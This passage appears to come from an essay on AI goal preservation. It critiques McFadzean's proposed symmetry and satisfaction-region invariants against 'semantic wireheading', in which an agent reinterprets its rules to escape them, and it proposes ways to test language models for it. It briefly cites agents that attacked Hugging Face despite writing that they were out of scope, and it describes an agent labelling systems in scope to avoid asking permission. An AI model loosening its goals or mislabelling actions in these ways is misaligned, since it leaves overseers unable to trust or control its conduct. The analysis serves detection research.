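McFadzean's other proposed condition, the refinement symmetry invariant or RSI, concerns the pattern of an agent's rules. The rule "the kitchen and the hall are both swept" treats the two rooms alike, so exchanging them leaves it unchanged. The rule "if the kitchen is swept, the hall is swept" doesn't survive the exchange. The RSI forbids a refinement to create new exchanges of this kind. McFadzean (2025), in *Making Refinement Symmetry Precise and Testable*, writes it as

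Gauge(C_new) / Red(C_new) ≅ Φ(Gauge(C_old))

C is the agent's system of rules. Gauge(C) is the set of exchanges that leave the rules' connections and violations unchanged, and Red(C) contains the exchanges that affect only "representational detail", such as two names for one thing. The slash means that exchanges count as the same if they differ only in such detail. Φ maps the old exchanges to the new system, and ≅ means that the exchanges in the two collections combine in the same way. In words, the agent should have the same symmetries after learning as before, apart from harmless duplication.

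McFadzean needs an example that this condition rejects and the ATI accepts, because otherwise one invariant would be enough. He only outlines one, which he calls "interpretive symmetry injection". The agent's satisfaction region treats two roles alike but its rules distinguish them, until a refinement makes the rules treat them alike too. A robot with two rooms to sweep can illustrate his outline. Its rules are at first "sweep the kitchen" and "if you sweep the kitchen, sweep the hall", and the refinement changes them to "sweep the kitchen" and "sweep the hall".

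| Kitchen swept? | Hall swept? | Old rules broken | New rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | None | None |
| Yes | No | "If you sweep the kitchen, sweep the hall" | "Sweep the hall" |
| No | Yes | "Sweep the kitchen" | "Sweep the kitchen" |
| No | No | "Sweep the kitchen" | Both |

Only the top row satisfies either pair of rules, so the ATI allows the new pair. The new pair is symmetrical, because exchanging the rooms only swaps the two rules. But the robot does not seem to have escaped anything, since no situation that used to be a failure is now a success. The new rules are even slightly stricter on a lazy robot. Sweeping nothing used to break one rule, the same number as sweeping one room. Now it breaks two.

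The change could do harm in one way. Suppose the kitchen came first because the family prepares food there, and the robot gave the first rule priority whenever it was short of time. With symmetrical rules, it no longer has a reason to prefer the kitchen. This is a loss, but it isn't semantic wireheading, because the goal is no easier to meet. A test that compared which rules each situation breaks would also detect the loss, without any reference to symmetry.

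The formula may not reject this example. As written, an exchange belongs to Gauge(C) only if it leaves exactly the same rules broken in every situation. A robot that sweeps only the kitchen breaks the hall rule, and after the exchange it breaks the kitchen rule instead. The exchange therefore doesn't qualify, and the RSI has nothing to reject. To reject this example, the definition must allow rules to be swapped along with rooms.

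If we read the definitions strictly, they seem to leave the RSI nothing to forbid. McFadzean wants to permit redundancy, which leaves the pattern of violations unchanged, and to forbid "interpretive slack", which changes which situations satisfy which rules. But Gauge(C) already excludes any exchange that changes the pattern of violations. Everything in Gauge(C) is therefore redundancy by his own description, so dividing by redundancy leaves only the exchange that does nothing. A narrower definition of "representational detail" could avoid this, but the study notes don't include one.

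The formula also has a more ordinary mistake. Suppose the robot keeps a backup copy of its entry for "dusty", and the two copies always agree. Exchanging them is harmless, and McFadzean intends the RSI to allow it. Gauge(C) now has two members, exchanging the copies and doing nothing, and both count as redundancy. The robot then learns what colour the chairs are, which is unrelated to its rules. The left side of the formula removes the redundancy and has one member, while the right side carries it over and has two. The sides don't match, so the formula rejects the new knowledge. Removing redundancy on both sides would fix this. The formula comes from the study notes, so the mistake may not be McFadzean's.

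McFadzean (2025) also gives a second version in *Semantic Gauge Symmetry Under Ontological Enrichment*. It requires a one-to-one matching between the carried-over old rules and the new ones that preserves their connections and violations. It also contains the "if and only if" clause tried earlier on the dormant rooms. With the repaired matching of old and new situations, that clause stops the satisfaction region from growing or shrinking. The ATI then adds nothing, because it forbids only growth. This version therefore undermines McFadzean's claim that the two invariants are independent, and it would also stop a robot from taking an extra precaution.

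### Is every weaker test porous?

*Failure Theorems* uses the shadow predicate and the symmetry example to claim that any criterion that doesn't entail both the RSI and the ATI is "porous", meaning that it accepts some change that gives the agent an escape route. In the proof, a criterion that doesn't entail the ATI accepts the shadow predicate, and one that doesn't entail the RSI accepts the injected symmetry.

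The first case doesn't follow. A criterion fails to entail the ATI if it accepts any change that the ATI rejects, and that change need not be the shadow predicate. Suppose a criterion rejects every new condition unless the condition predicts the harm that the rule was there to prevent. It rejects the dormant tag but accepts the coffee exemption, which lets the gas agent stay with its coffee. The ATI rejects that exemption, so this criterion doesn't entail the ATI, yet it still rejects the theorem's example.

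A defender could repair the proof by choosing, for each criterion, a change that the criterion accepts and the ATI rejects. By definition, that change enlarges the satisfaction region, but the "escape route" might then be only a justified exemption. The second case has the same weakness, because the injected symmetry leaves the satisfaction region unchanged. If "escape route" just means a violation of the RSI or the ATI, the theorem is true, but it doesn't help a designer decide whether she should want either one.

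Even a sound proof would show only that both conditions are necessary, and a designer also needs to know whether they are sufficient. McFadzean (2025), in *Trying to Break RSI and ATI on Purpose*, reports that the invariants and the definition of refinement together stopped all four harmful changes he tried and allowed a harmless duplication. He concludes that "The defense grid holds", but this is weak evidence because he designed both the defence and the attacks.

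The robot with a noon deadline could decide that its sweeping rule applies only before noon, which would free it from sweeping once it is late. This change, described earlier, passes both the ATI and the quotient form of the RSI. It passes the RSI because dustiness, sweeping and punctuality play different parts in the rules, so neither the old pair of rules nor the new one has any symmetry. The change would fail McFadzean's second version of the RSI, which depends on which rules each situation breaks. It would also fail one of the five conditions in *What It Means for Meaning to Survive Refinement* (McFadzean, 2025), which requires that a change not arbitrarily weaken a rule. Comparing the rules one at a time reveals the change, without using symmetry or the size of the satisfaction region.

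McFadzean (2025) says in *Downstream Alignment Under Ontological Refinement* that the two invariants guarantee neither good behaviour nor human survival. A robot whose goal was to keep the floor dirty could satisfy both invariants forever. But McFadzean also claims to specify "the only form a solution could possibly take", and mainly supports this with the argument about porous criteria.

### What a tester would need from a neural network

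All of these tests are easy to run on a robot with eight situations and a rule in plain English. They are harder to run on a neural network, the kind of system behind language models, because it stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, none of which is labeled "authorized".

| Test | What it needs | Nearest substitute for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring by the old meaning | A record of the earlier meaning | A saved copy of the earlier model |
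| Vacuity detection | An explicit rule and a full model of what the system can do | The tester's own rule, applied to logs of what the agent did |
| Goal laundering | Two readings and a measure of prediction | Prompts that offer both readings |
| Relabeling and indexical swap | A way to rename things without changing anything else | Matched pairs of prompts |
| ATI | Every situation before and after, correctly matched | A large sample of cases, judged by both copies |
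| RSI | The complete pattern of the agent's rules | None that is close |

Comparing a model with a saved copy of itself is the most promising test. People forget what they used to mean by a word, and hospitals lose their old records, but a developer can keep a model unchanged and ask it about new cases years later. A tester could give the copies from before and after training the same 1,000 descriptions of actions and ask which actions the rules allow. She wouldn't need to find the concept inside either network, or to match old situations with new ones, since both copies read the same text.

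A small loophole takes a large sample to detect. If the new copy wrongly accepts 1% of the cases that the old one rejected, a tester who tries 300 of the rejected cases has a 95% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If it wrongly accepts only one in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 cases for the same chance. She can get by with fewer if she chooses cases where a looser reading would make the goal easier to satisfy, since she should expect to find the loophole there.

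Language models also change their answers for no good reason, so a few changed verdicts prove little. The direction of the changes is more informative. Suppose the two copies disagree about 60 of the 1,000 cases. If the new copy is more lenient in 30 and stricter in 30, it is probably just inconsistent. If it is more lenient in 55 and stricter in five, chance is a very poor explanation, because 60 fair coin flips would give 55 or more heads less than once in a billion tries. The new copy could still have learned something that justifies the leniency, and someone would have to read the 55 cases to find out.

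This method has two weaknesses. The old copy may not understand a new kind of situation, and then its judgment is no more reliable than the diamond agent's old idea of carbon. A model may also judge by one standard and act by another. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would presumably have answered a written question about scope correctly, since they wrote during the attack that they were out of scope. A tester should therefore compare what the two copies do as well as what they say is allowed.

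A tester can use logs of past actions for a limited vacuity check. Suppose an agent has the rule "if a system is out of scope, ask before touching it", and labels each system it touches as in or out of scope. The log shows 200 actions, all labelled "in scope", and no questions. If the tester replaces "ask before touching it" with "false", the rule becomes "never touch a system that is out of scope", and the log still passes. The agent may have behaved well. But if the tester's own list puts eight of those systems out of scope, the rule never applied because of how the agent labelled them. This check requires an independent list, but no access to the inside of the agent's neural network.

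Looking inside the network could help where behaviour is ambiguous, but detecting which features it represents is not enough. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell from a network's internal activity whether some feature is present in its input. A probe for dust would work equally well before and after the robot stopped counting dust as dirt, because the robot still sees dust and needs to predict where it will settle. Semantic wireheading changes how the goal depends on that information, which the probe doesn't measure.

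A tester could learn more by artificially strengthening the internal activity that represents dust and watching what the robot does. The robot that counts dust as dirt should reach for its brush, and the other should continue what it was doing. To compare a network before and after training, she would have to find the same feature in both versions, but training may have moved it or spread it over other features. Labeling examples is also harder for "authorized" than for "dust", which she can photograph. Whether an action is authorized depends on what a user has agreed to, so she would have to decide many borderline cases herself before training a probe, and the probe would reflect her interpretation of the word.
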